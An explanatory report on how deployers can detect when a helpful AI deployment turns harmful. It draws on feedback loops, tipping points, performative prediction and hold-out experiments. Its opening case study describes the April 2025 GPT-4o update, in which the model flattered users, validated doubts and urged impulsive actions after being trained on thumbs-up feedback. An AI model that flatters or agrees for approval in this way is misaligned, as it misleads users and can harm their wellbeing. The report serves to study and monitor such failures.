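# Detecting when a beneficial AI deployment turns harmful

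## How a helpful deployment can start doing harm

Organisations usually test an artificial intelligence (AI) system before putting it into use, and many systems help the people they affect, but a helpful system can later become harmful. An update may alter its behaviour, people may begin to use it in ways its makers did not plan for, or its own outputs may change the data it later takes in. Detecting the harm requires finding out, soon enough to act, whether people are better off with the system than they would be without it. Several fields have tools for parts of this problem. Online platforms measure effects with randomised experiments, statisticians have a theory of how to spot a change quickly in noisy data, and ecologists, climate scientists and economists look for statistical signs that a sudden shift is near.

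### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In one well-documented case from April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) adds that the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

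The fault arose in training. OpenAI scores a model's responses with a mix of reward signals (is the answer correct, is it safe, do users like it) and adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, and also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI's first, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the error to focusing too much on short-term feedback and too little on how people's use of the chatbot evolves over time.

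The usual checks did not stop the release. Offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of test questions without live users, generally looked good. So did the A/B test, which gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with everyone else's. The New York Times, citing four employees, reported that users in the test preferred the new version's responses and were more likely to come back daily (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*). Some expert testers, however, thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone opened a chat channel to discuss the sycophancy. But OpenAI had no release test that measured sycophancy, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022, and OpenAI released the new version based on the evaluations and the A/B test.

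The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained at once. One asked mockingly whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the chatbot replied that it "has potential". By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before every conversation. It started a full rollback on Monday and finished around 24 hours later, about five days after the rollout began.

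That was quick, probably in large part because the flattery was so absurd. A milder form had already gone uncorrected, and perhaps unnoticed. The version OpenAI restored dated from late March, and the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates, which included that one, had been too sycophantic. Also in March, company leaders had received a series of puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress.

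It is harder to say how much harm the update did. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who were hospitalised and three who died. But those cases were not confined to the few days of the April version, and a count of cases doesn't show how many crises would have happened anyway. Experiments provide stronger evidence of the effects of sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. Those who used the sycophantic model became about 25% more convinced that they were in the right and about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. Yet in this and two related experiments, participants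 rated the sycophantic responses as higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more inclined to use it again. If the same holds outside the laboratory, users will give more thumbs-ups and return more often as the advice gets worse.

The harm does not appear on every measure. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) tested chatbots that were more sycophantic than any of the language models it compared them with, and they did not polarise participants' choices. Nobody has published an estimate of the April update's overall effect on users. OpenAI has said that releasing it was the wrong call, so it was worse than the version before. For many users, though, ChatGPT with the update was probably still no worse than having no chatbot at all.

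### Effects, loops and alarms

Much confusion about whether a deployment has become harmful comes from not stating what it is being compared with. The *effect* of a system is the difference between outcomes with it and outcomes without it. If a new route gets a commuter to work in 30 minutes, and the old one would have taken 40 that morning, the effect is a saving of ten minutes. The *counterfactual* is what would have happened without the system, here the 40-minute drive. The commuter took the new route and so can't observe the counterfactual, but can estimate it from other mornings or other drivers.

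A *sign change* is the point at which something's net effect turns from benefit to harm. Painkillers relieve headaches, yet someone who takes them most days for months can end up with more headaches than they would have had without the pills. A *regime change* is a lasting shift in how a system behaves, whether or not the sign of its effect changes. An office that switched to home working in 2020 and never went back has changed regime, whether or not its staff are better off. Climate and ecosystem researchers use the similar term "regime shift" more narrowly. *Glossary* (Abrams, Lenton and colleagues, 2023) defines it as a move from one stable state to another. Few people have shown that an AI deployment has such stable states, so the broader meaning is safer to use.

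In a *feedback loop*, a system's outputs change its own later inputs. For example, a microphone squeals when it is held too close to its own loudspeaker. ChatGPT had a slower feedback loop once users' reactions to its answers became training data for later versions. Recommender systems also have one, because they learn from clicks on items they selected.

Loops can produce a *tipping point*, a value of some driver beyond which the current state can no longer hold. A book pushed slowly over the edge of a table stays there until about half of it hangs in the air, and a little further on it falls. Some shifts also show *hysteresis*, meaning that undoing the cause does not by itself undo the shift. A café that loses its regulars by raising its prices may not get them back by lowering them again. Abrams and colleagues define hysteresis more strictly, requiring that the driver go back well past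 the point where the shift occurred before the old state returns. Skills that people lose while an AI system does the work for them may behave similarly.

A *false alarm* is an alarm raised when no change has happened. *Detection delay* is the time between a change and the alarm for it. Reducing one tends to increase the other. *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) describes the standard problem as minimizing the average delay while keeping false alarms under a fixed limit. In a worked example from *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021), the alarm sounds 60 samples after the average of a noisy series shifts. That delay is about two months at one sample a day, or one second at 60 samples a second. A lower alarm threshold would shorten the delay, but in the same example it produces a false alarm at sample 112, before the shift.

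### Whether the effect reverses, and how fast

An AI deployment can become harmful suddenly or gradually, though people often speak of AI "tipping into harm" as if the change had to be sudden. The IPCC's *Glossary*, from the United Nations' climate science panel, calls a change abrupt when it is substantially faster than the typical rate of change in the system's history. That definition applies whether the change is good or bad. Real deployments include examples of both sudden and gradual change, for better and for worse.

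The GPT-4o update was abrupt, and it very likely turned the chatbot from helpful to harmful for some users. A user whose reckless plan it endorsed would probably have been better off with no answer, but people who wanted help with a spreadsheet still got it. A deployment can therefore become harmful for one group while its average effect across all users stays positive. The change can happen faster in trading, as in the flash crash of 2010, when US share prices plunged and largely recovered within an hour.

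A reversal can also take years. Facebook kept a random group of users on a version of its ranking system that lacked some of the terms used to assess content quality, including those aimed at clickbait. After one month these users were more active than others by most metrics, with impressions up by around 0.4%. After two years they were less active. Activity on the platform is only a rough guide to whether people were better off. The example comes from *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), a summary of a workshop with 26 experts from online platforms and universities.

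Growth in use can turn a benefit into a harm even when the software stays the same. Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024), in *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services*, simulated morning traffic in Florence, Milan and Rome while raising the share of cars that followed a navigation service from zero to 100% in steps of ten points, with the run at zero as the counterfactual. In heavy traffic in Rome, Bing Maps reduced carbon dioxide emissions most when 20% of cars followed it, but at high adoption emissions were 9.10% above the counterfactual. The service gives similar answers to similar requests, so it sends more cars down the same few roads, which in Rome were already busy. The outcome depends on the city. In Milan, Google Maps and most of the TomTom services kept cutting emissions up to full adoption, by 19 to 22%. The simulations leave out the loop in which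 a service reacts to traffic it has created, and Cornacchia and colleagues expect that loop to make the concentration worse.

Many effects fade without reversing. Sigerson and colleagues report that when Pinterest introduced badging, a type of in-app notification marker, daily active users rose by 7%, but the gain later shrank to 2.5%. In other cases, a system's performance clearly drifts, but it is unknown whether the system has become harmful. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four AI systems in routine use at a large healthcare organisation, whose models and decision thresholds stayed the same during the study. The performance of all four drifted from what it had been in validation, often starting with calibration, the match between predicted risks and how often the predicted events occur. The study measured the quality of predictions, not what happened to patients,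 so it does not show whether any of the systems began to do harm.

The remaining combination is a sudden drop in a system that goes on being useful. In spring 2026 Anthropic made three changes to Claude Code, its AI programming tool, and each made the tool worse for some users. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* gives the dates:

| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed | Days |
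|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort, to cut waiting times | 4 March | 7 April | 34 |
| Bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | 26 March | 10 April | 15 |
| Instruction to keep answers short | 16 April | 20 April | 4 |

There is no evidence that programmers would have done better without the tool, and one of Anthropic's evaluations measured a 3% loss from the third change. Yet the first two faults lasted far longer than the GPT-4o episode. Anthropic says the complaints were hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback at first, and its internal tests did not initially reproduce the problems. The three changes also affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague, general decline.

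Sigerson and colleagues record broad agreement among platform experts that short-run and long-run effects usually have the same sign, unlike in the Facebook and GPT-4o cases, and that published work overstates reversals because they make better stories. In 200 A/B tests at Netflix, the launch decision based on two weeks of data would have matched the decision based on two months in 95% of cases. This is reassuring about ordinary product changes but less so about harm, because the comparisons use business metrics and two months is short. The experts also said that reversals cluster in certain areas, including changes to signals of content quality. Rewarding a chatbot for answers that users like in the moment, at the expense of the signals that kept it honest, looks very much like that kind of change.

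### What a deployer has to do

A deployer, the organisation that puts a system into use, has five tasks. The first is to diagnose which kinds of change the system is open to, whether through updates, growing use, altered habits or a feedback loop. OpenAI could have listed user approval as a risk as soon as it became a reward signal. The second is to measure the system's effect against a credible counterfactual, on outcomes that matter to the people affected. Without that, an alarm may track the wrong quantity, as OpenAI's A/B test did in April 2025. The third is to detect a change soon after it happens without too many false alarms.

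Anticipating the change is more ambitious, because it requires a warning beforehand. OpenAI had one before the release, when its expert testers felt uneasy, but it had no rule for weighing a hunch against good numbers.

The last task is to respond, and a deployer needs to plan the response before detecting a problem. A rollback helps only if the earlier version was sound, and users may resist losing a version they are attached to. When OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o on 13 February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported a revolt among the model's remaining users, who by the company's figures were 0.1% of the total, or perhaps 100,000 people a day.

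## Working out which kind of change a deployment is exposed to

Whether a deployer could get a warning depends on how the change happens. *Tipping points in open systems* (Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2011), a paper about the climate, distinguishes three ways a system can leave its usual state: a slow drift to a tipping point, a random shock, and outside conditions that change faster than the system can adjust. An AI deployment can also change in one step through an update, or its net effect can pass smoothly from benefit to harm without a tipping point.

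An imagined case can illustrate most of these kinds of change. A software company adds an AI assistant to a forum where experienced volunteers answer newcomers' questions. At first everyone benefits, because the assistant quickly answers the dull questions.

### Drifts, shocks, fast drivers and updates

In a slow drift, the assistant takes a slightly larger share of the questions each month. Some volunteers lose interest and leave, so answers take longer and more newcomers turn to the assistant. The forum keeps working until the assistant's share grows so large that the remaining volunteers can't keep the forum going, and it empties. Statistical warnings are most likely to work for this kind of change. As many tipping points approach, a system recovers more and more slowly from small disturbances, which also raises the autocorrelation and variance of its measurements. The forum might take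 a month to recover from a holiday lull that used to take a week.

Even then, a useful warning depends on four conditions, which Ashwin, Bastiaansen and colleagues (2025) list in *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades*: the driver moves much more slowly than the system recovers, random noise is small, analysts can estimate the system's stability reliably, and the trend in stability lasts long enough to extrapolate. A product that its developer updates every few weeks probably won't meet the last condition. They also simulated a slow system whose collapse tips a faster one that depends on it. Warnings for the faster system typically came only on the timescale of the slow system's collapse, not the much longer timescale of the original drift.

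Falling variance does not prove that a system is safe. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes (2026), in *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, describe systems in which recovery speeds up and variance falls before the transition because the range of safe states is narrowing.

A random shock can empty the forum while the assistant's share stays constant. For example, a bitter argument one week might drive out half the volunteers. No measurement can predict when such an event will happen, but a deployer may be able to estimate how likely one is. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes set out the standard formula for escape through random noise, in which the chance of leaving the state within a time T is about 1 − exp(−T/τ), where τ is the average wait. If the average wait is 50 months, the chance is 21% in any one year, however quiet the year before was. The average wait grows exponentially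 with the ratio of the depth of the "well" that holds the system in place to the variance of the noise. When that ratio is 6, doubling the variance makes the average wait about 20 times shorter.

More noise also raises the variance of the measurements, so a deployer watching for slow drift may get a false alarm about a tipping point, but the danger of a shock has still grown. In *Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions*, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2025) suggest other indicators for cases where critical slowing down fails as a warning sign. One is flickering, in which a system briefly enters its other stable state and returns. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes are more cautious, because random excursions can look like flickering in a system that has no second stable state.

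With a fast driver, the speed of the change causes the harm, and the same change made slowly would be harmless. Suppose the assistant takes the easy questions, so the average difficulty of the rest rises by 3 points a month. The volunteers are learning, but they need four months to close about 63% of any gap, so they will end up trailing by 3 × 4 = 12 points. If they give up once they trail by more than 10 points, the forum fails. At 2 points a month, they would trail by only 8 and could keep going. Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues derive the same rule for a simple linear system, which tips when its lag behind a moving equilibrium exceeds a "tipping radius". Fang and colleagues find a narrow margin in a small climate model whose parameters move between fixed start and end values. The temperature keeps up at a rate setting of 0.16 and tips at 0.18.

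Slowing down gives no warning on this route, because the system is still stable under the conditions at each moment. A deployer can watch the lag, if it is measurable, and compare the speed of the rollout with the time people need to adapt. But the radius is hard to know before anyone has crossed it.

Step changes include new model versions, edited system prompts, altered thresholds and changes of supplier. Examples are the GPT-4o update of April 2025 and the faulty software release that caused huge losses at the trading firm Knight Capital in 2012. Live data from before the change can't contain a warning, because the cause isn't there yet. But somebody usually knows the date of an update, so the deployer can test the new version first and release it in stages. The deployer can't do this when a supplier changes a model without telling its customers.

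These routes are difficult to tell apart afterwards from data alone. O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, give five criteria for a classic tipping point: an abrupt shift, a positive feedback behind it, a gradual change in the driver, two or more separate clusters of values, and hysteresis. A step change produces only the abrupt shift and the clusters. When they classified the plant and animal plankton of nine lakes separately, only 4 of the 18 records met the definition, even though lakes are a textbook example of tipping. Most AI deployments have shorter records than a lake and are updated frequently, so a deployer will usually learn more from studying how the system works than from its past data.

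### When the benefit shrinks through zero

The remaining route does not require instability. Suppose an insurer delegates a share s of its claims decisions to an AI system, and the net benefit, in some unit, is 12s − 20s². The first term is the benefit from time saved, and the second is the harm from errors. The harm grows with the square of s because staff who decide fewer claims themselves also get worse at spotting the system's mistakes.

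| Share delegated | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net effect | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0 | −1.4 | −8.0 |

The effect peaks at s = 0.3, where its slope, 12 − 40s, is zero, and the effect is negative above s = 0.6. It changes smoothly at 0.6, and the full benefit returns if the insurer cuts delegation back to 0.3. Recovery from small disturbances does not slow down, so a search for signs of a tipping point would find nothing.

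This route nevertheless gives the clearest advance warning, provided the insurer measures the effect at more than one level of use. Between 0.3 and 0.6, the system still helps overall, but each further increase in delegation does harm. A single measurement would miss this, because the effect is 1.0 at a share of both 0.1 and 0.5. Measurements at 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 show an increasingly steep decline, and a curve through them reaches zero at 0.6. Such a forecast fails if the shape of the curve changes, for instance because experienced staff leave.

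The navigation service in the Rome simulations followed a similar curve as more drivers adopted it. A language model can also follow this curve if its developers optimise it too hard for an imperfect reward.

### Feedback gain

Slow drifts often work through a feedback loop. The most useful number for describing a loop is its *feedback gain*, the fraction of a disturbance that remains after one trip round it. At a gain of 0.5, a disturbance of 10 units shrinks to 5, then 2.5, and after five rounds to 0.3. At 0.9, it is still 5.9 after five rounds. At 1.05, it reaches 12.8 after five rounds and keeps growing until something else stops it, such as running out of users or money.

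After one round, a disturbance of 10 units shrinks to 9 if the multiplier is 0.9 and grows to 10.5 if it is 1.05, a difference that ordinary noise could hide. At 1.05, the disturbance takes 15 rounds to double. That is more than a year if a round is a monthly retraining, but it may be less than a second if a round is an exchange of orders between trading programs.

A loop with a gain below 1 can still do a lot of damage if the disturbance continues. If a biased source of data adds 10 units every round, the total approaches 10/(1 − gain), which is 20 units at a gain of 0.5, 100 at 0.9 and 1,000 at 0.99. Recovery also slows as the gain rises. Shrinking a disturbance to a hundredth of its size takes 7 rounds at a gain of 0.5, 44 at 0.9 and 459 at 0.99. Researchers look for this slowing near a tipping point, so a gain that rises gradually towards 1 may give a warning, but an update that raises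 it from 0.8 to 1.1 overnight does not.

Gain can also be negative. When drivers crowd onto the road an app recommends, the road slows down, the app sends the next drivers elsewhere, and the error changes sign each time. These swings die out if the gain is between −1 and 0 and grow if it is below −1.

### Models that change their own training data

Many AI systems create such a feedback loop through their training data. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) developed a mathematical theory of this in *Performative Prediction*. They call a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. In their main example, a bank predicts that an applicant is likely to default and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. The bank then trains its next model on the result.

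A deployment's influence on the outcomes it predicts may be intended and beneficial. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) discusses US school districts that predict which students are unlikely to graduate and then give them extra help. If the help works, some of those students graduate and the predictions about them turn out wrong. A monitor that tracked only accuracy would record a fault even though the help had worked.

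Developers usually respond to shifting data by retraining. Perdomo and colleagues asked when repeated retraining settles on a *performatively stable* model, meaning one that retraining on the data it produces would leave unchanged. Their answer depends on three quantities:

- The *sensitivity*, ε, limits how far the data move when the model's parameters move by one unit. They measure the movement of the data by the earth mover's distance, roughly the least work needed to reshape one distribution into another.
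- The *smoothness*, β, limits how fast the slope of the loss can change as the data or the model change. The loss is the measure of error that training minimises.
- The *strong convexity*, γ, is a minimum curvature. The loss must rise from its lowest point at least as steeply as a bowl of that curvature.

If the developer moves the model by one unit, the data move by at most ε, which changes the slope of the loss by at most βε. Because the loss has curvature of at least γ, this shifts its minimum by at most βε/γ, and that minimum is the next model. The feedback gain is therefore at most εβ/γ, and retraining is certain to settle when this is below 1, which means ε < γ/β. With γ = 1 and β = 4, for example, this guarantee requires a sensitivity below 0.25.

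Perdomo and colleagues tested this on a simulated lender, using data on 18,357 people. Applicants could adjust three of their ten recorded features, such as the number of open credit lines, to get a better score. Retraining settled within a few rounds when applicants could shift these features only slightly, but never settled when they could shift them a great deal. The condition was stricter than necessary in this case. The researchers also tried a gentler form of retraining, which takes one small step at a time and has a tighter limit on sensitivity. None of the sensitivities they tried met that limit, yet retraining still settled at the small ones. A deployer who doesn't meet the condition has no guarantee of stability and should start measuring, but need not assume that the loop is unstable.

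The theory also fits modern systems imperfectly, because the loss of a neural network is not convex. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) slightly changes the sensitivity condition and shows that retraining can then converge without convexity.

Measuring the gain may be easier than calculating it from ε, β and γ. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) shows that in a simple model, the predictions of three successive versions are enough. Suppose a video platform predicts that people will watch a video for 10 minutes, then for 14 after one retraining and 17.2 after the next. The changes are 4 and 3.2, so the gain is 3.2/4 = 0.8. If nothing else changes, the prediction will settle at 30 minutes, of which 6 come from the video's own appeal and 24 from the platform promoting what it expects people to watch. The method fails if the audience's tastes drift between retrainings,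 because the ratio then reflects the drift as well as the gain.

Hardt applies similar arithmetic to language models trained partly on their own output. If a tenth of the data in every round is good, fresh text, nine tenths of the gap between the model and that text remains after the round, which is a gain of 0.9. In theory, the gap shrinks to a tenth of its original size after 22 rounds, but does not shrink if there is no fresh text.

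### When retraining does not settle

If the condition fails, retraining may go back and forth forever. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, every outcome is 0 when the model predicts a half or more, and 1 when it predicts less. Each retrained model fits the latest data perfectly but is wrong as soon as the developer deploys it, so the predictions alternate between 1 and 0. Real decisions can produce similar jumps in outcomes. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) describes a case in Wisconsin, where students' chances of graduating jump at the predicted score below which schools intervene. A small change in the model moves some students across that threshold and abruptly changes their outcomes.

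Behaviour can also become chaotic, so that tiny differences at the start lead to quite different paths. Piliouras and Yu (2022), in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, studied several models that predict the same outcome and together push it away from their predictions, as hedge funds might when they trade on price forecasts. They proved that, for any fixed learning rate, chaos sets in once the models' combined influence is large enough. In their simulations, models with a low learning rate settled at a stable value, while a higher rate combined with strong influence made both the models and their errors chaotic. A company could therefore test its own system thoroughly, find it stable, and still help to destabilise a market once enough competitors deploy similar systems. The proof covers a very simple type of model, so it shows that such chaos is possible, but not how common it is.

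A better search algorithm is not an easy solution either. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that once εβ/γ is even slightly above 1, finding a stable model is in general as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a game, and computer scientists expect no efficient method for doing that.

One partial remedy is regularisation, which penalises large predictions. In Hardt's model, a penalty of strength δ divides the gain by 1 + δ, so a penalty of 1 would cut the video platform's gain from 0.8 to 0.4. A strong enough penalty stabilises any positive feedback in that model, but Anagnostides and colleagues warn that extra regularisation can remove the meaningful stable points along with the instability. Another partial remedy is to deploy a random mixture of successive models. Farina and Perdomo proved that a mixture from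 a suitable learning method becomes stable however strongly people react to the predictions, even if their response is not smooth. But it may be awkward to explain to a loan applicant that the decision depended on which model was randomly selected.

A stable loop can still be harmful. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs a problem in which the only stable model is also the worst possible one, judged by its errors on the data it produces. Retraining in that problem reliably settles on this model whenever εβ/γ is between 0.5 and 1. Perdomo and colleagues showed that stable models lie close to the best one when sensitivity is low, but "best" here means most accurate, so the result doesn't rule out harm. For example, a bank can predict defaults very accurately while its own interest rates cause many of them.

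### Questions to ask about a deployment

A deployer can work through these questions before launch and again whenever the system or its use changes much. Most deployments will be exposed to several kinds of change at once, and one can lead to another. For example, slow drift can leave a system unable to withstand a shock it would once have survived.

- Who can change the system in one step, and would the deployer know? This includes suppliers of models and data.
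- Does the effect depend on how much people use the system? If so, what is it at half the present level, and what might it be at double?
- Do the outputs affect later inputs, and by what path? How long does one round take, and what do successive retrainings suggest about the gain?
- Do other organisations run similar systems that act on the same people, roads or prices?
- How long does it take to return to normal after a small disturbance, and has that time been growing?
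- What is the largest shock so far, and what would one twice as large do?
- Is use growing faster than staff, users or institutions can adapt?
- If the deployer cut back or withdrew the system, would the old state return? A trial withdrawal in one office or region is a better guide than opinion.

| Route | Possible advance warning | Suitable monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Slow drift to a tipping point | Sometimes: slower recovery from small disturbances | Recovery times and feedback gain as the driver rises |
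| Random shock | None of the date, though the risk may be possible to estimate | Stress tests beforehand, and fast detection afterwards |
| Driver too fast to follow | No slowing down, but perhaps a growing lag | Speed of the rollout against the time people need to adapt |
| Step change | None in live data | Tests before release, staged rollout and a log of all changes, including suppliers' |
| Smooth crossing of zero | Yes, if the deployer measures the effect repeatedly | Effect at several levels of use, compared with similar cases without the system |

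## Measuring whether the deployment helps or harms

Most deployers already track accuracy, engagement or user satisfaction, but none of these shows whether people are better off with the system than without it. Engagement and satisfaction measure the wrong outcome, as the sycophantic chatbots showed. Twitter's engagement-based ranking also left readers angrier than a chronological feed did, according to *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. Accuracy compares predictions with what happened while the system was in use, so it doesn't show what would have happened without it.

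### Accurate predictions that harm patients

A model can even become more accurate because it does harm. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer because of the side effects. The hospital reserves the treatment for those likely to live longest, using a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate. Patients with fast-growing tumours do die sooner, but their tumours also respond better to radiotherapy. The hospital therefore stops treating the patients who would have benefited and keeps treating those who don't benefit.

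The table below illustrates this case with invented numbers. It also shows a helpful deployment, in which doctors start giving a preventive drug to patients a model predicts are at high risk of a heart attack. The measure of accuracy is the AUC, the chance that the model correctly ranks two random patients with different outcomes, with ties counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

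| | Before the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| **Radiotherapy:** alive at six months, slow-growing tumours | 70 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| Alive at six months, fast-growing tumours | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| AUC | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| **Preventive drug:** heart attacks, low-risk patients | 10 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Heart attacks, high-risk patients | 30 of 100 | 15 of 100 |
| AUC | 0.66 | 0.56 |

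With the radiotherapy model, 20 more patients die within six months and the AUC rises, because the hospital has withdrawn treatment from the people with the worst predictions. With the heart model, 15 people avoid a heart attack and the AUC falls, because the high-risk patients now fare more like everyone else. A hospital that tracked only the AUC would approve the radiotherapy model and might withdraw the heart model.

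A model's accuracy on past records does not determine whether the new treatment policy helps patients. In simulations by van Amsterdam and colleagues, some harmful policies raised the AUC by more than 0.1, and this did not require extreme treatment effects. A hospital that knows whom it treated before can sometimes infer from the change in AUC whether the policy helps or harms. But the proof assumes that the model uses a single yes-or-no feature, that the hospital used to treat either everyone or no one, and that the mix of patients stays the same. The researchers recommend this check only for models that hospitals have already deployed without a proper trial.

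Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that if a model is well calibrated both before and after deployment, then deployment either changed nobody's treatment or changed it only for patients to whom the change made no difference. Steady calibration is therefore not reassuring. A useful model should lose some calibration, just as graduation forecasts turn out wrong when extra help for students works. This makes the calibration drift that Kopanitsa found in four healthcare systems hard to interpret wherever staff acted on the predictions.

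Retraining a model on outcomes it has influenced can make its predictions worse. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, give the example of ECMO, a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body. A model predicts a 9% chance of survival for a stem-cell transplant patient with severe lung failure, and the hospital does not offer ECMO below 10%, so the patient dies. After retraining on such cases, the model predicts that similar patients have no chance of survival. Better ECMO technology would not change that prediction, because none of these patients receives ECMO. The opposite error happens when a model predicts septic shock early enough for doctors to prevent it. The patients it flagged stay well, so a model retrained on their records would underestimate the danger.

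### Monitoring when clinicians act on the output

Clinicians' responses to a model also distort the data a hospital uses to monitor it. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital unexpectedly within 30 days, so that clinicians can arrange follow-up appointments. Suppose it flags 100 patients, of whom 40 would return without follow-up. Clinicians arrange follow-up for 60 of the 100, including 30 of those 40. Only 10 of the 40 flagged patients without follow-up return, so among untreated patients the model's warnings appear to be right 25% of the time instead of 40%. Clinicians also pick out the riskier patients among those the model doesn't flag, which makes its all-clears look more accurate than they are.

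Feng and colleagues simulated 12 ways in which such a model could deteriorate. A monitor that ignored the clinicians' influence was the fastest to raise an alarm when the model got worse for all patients, partly because its readings had already dropped on deployment, but in other cases it was among the slowest. One correction gives extra weight to patients who received a treatment that was unlikely for someone like them. This fails if clinicians always follow the model, which they are more likely to do the more accurate it is. Randomising some treatment decisions solves that problem, but in the simulations it sped up detection only when the model got worse for patients given follow-up, the less common choice. The most sensitive of the corrected monitors checked whether the predicted risks were too extreme in any subgroup.

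Even a corrected monitor measures only the quality of the predictions. To learn whether patients do better with the model, the hospital has to compare them with patients treated without it.

### Hold-out groups

Four designs can provide a comparison:

| Design | What it needs | Main sources of bias | Who goes without the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-running hold-out | Random assignment and many people | Spillover between groups, shared training data | A small group, for months or years |
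| Switching on and off | Effects that appear and fade quickly | Carry-over between periods | Everyone, some of the time |
| Staggered roll-out | Several sites that start in random order | Effects that change over time | Late sites, until their turn |
| Interrupted time series | A long record from before the launch | Other changes at the same time | Nobody |

A hold-out group is a randomly chosen set of people who do not get the system or who keep an older version. When Twitter introduced personalised ranking in 2016, it left a random 1% of its users on a chronological feed. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) used this group, which included nearly 2 million daily active accounts, to find out which politicians' tweets the ranking amplified. A group that has never used the system also keeps skills that the system's users may lose. Without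 this comparison, a system can look useful merely because its users have forgotten how to manage on their own.

In an experiment on 8.56 million subscribers in early 2025, Netflix froze its recommender for a control group for 60 days while the rest received every update. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) found that the updates together increased viewing and shifted it from the most popular titles to moderately popular ones. Comparison with a frozen version can reveal harm from a combination of changes that each looked fine alone, like those OpenAI released in April 2025, if the deployer measures the right outcome. It can't show whether people would be better off with no system at all.

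Spillover between the groups biases these comparisons, and the direction depends on the setting. Twitter users with the chronological feed still saw posts that others had shared from the personalised feed, so Huszár and colleagues think their figures understate the effect. Competition tends to make a test overstate the effect. Suppose a hotel site has 100 rooms to sell and gives half its visitors a better booking assistant. If those visitors book 60 rooms and leave 40 for the others, the test shows a gain of 20 bookings, but the site would still sell only 100 rooms if everyone had the assistant. In *The Double Diagonal Estimator*, Chawla and Syrgkanis (2026) proved for a simplified marketplace that the standard estimate is too high. Their alternative randomises both sides of the market and gives an estimate that is too low, so in that model the true effect lies between the two.

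When two versions of a system train on shared data, a test comparing them can favour the worse one. Imagine a video site testing a version that shows only proven favourites against one that also tries unfamiliar videos. The *second* version makes some poor recommendations but uncovers new favourites. If both train on the pooled data, the first can recommend those new favourites without having made the poor recommendations, and may win the test although it would do worse alone. Li, Wang and Wang (2025) proved in *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* that this happens in standard mathematical models of recommenders when the worse version experiments too little. When the worse version experiments too much, the better one still wins. They suggest giving the apparent winner a growing share of users. If overall results get worse as its share rises, it is probably the worse version.

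A hold-out also needs to continue after an intervention ends, because the effects can persist. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a field experiment in which a platform ran a temporary campaign to promote social good. The recommender learned from users' responses, and the campaign made the platform more engaging even after it ended.

In a hospital, spillover may occur when a doctor learns from the system and then treats patients in both groups. The remedy is to randomise doctors, wards or whole hospitals instead of patients. Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider this kind of trial the best test of whether a prediction model is safe to deploy. Balcarcel and colleagues point out that such trials are often expensive and can take several years, by which time the model may be out of date.

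### How many people a hold-out needs

Small harms require large groups. Suppose that 5% of people have some bad outcome without the system, and the deployer wants to detect a rise to 5.5%. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of reporting one when there is none. With two equal groups, the number needed in each is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

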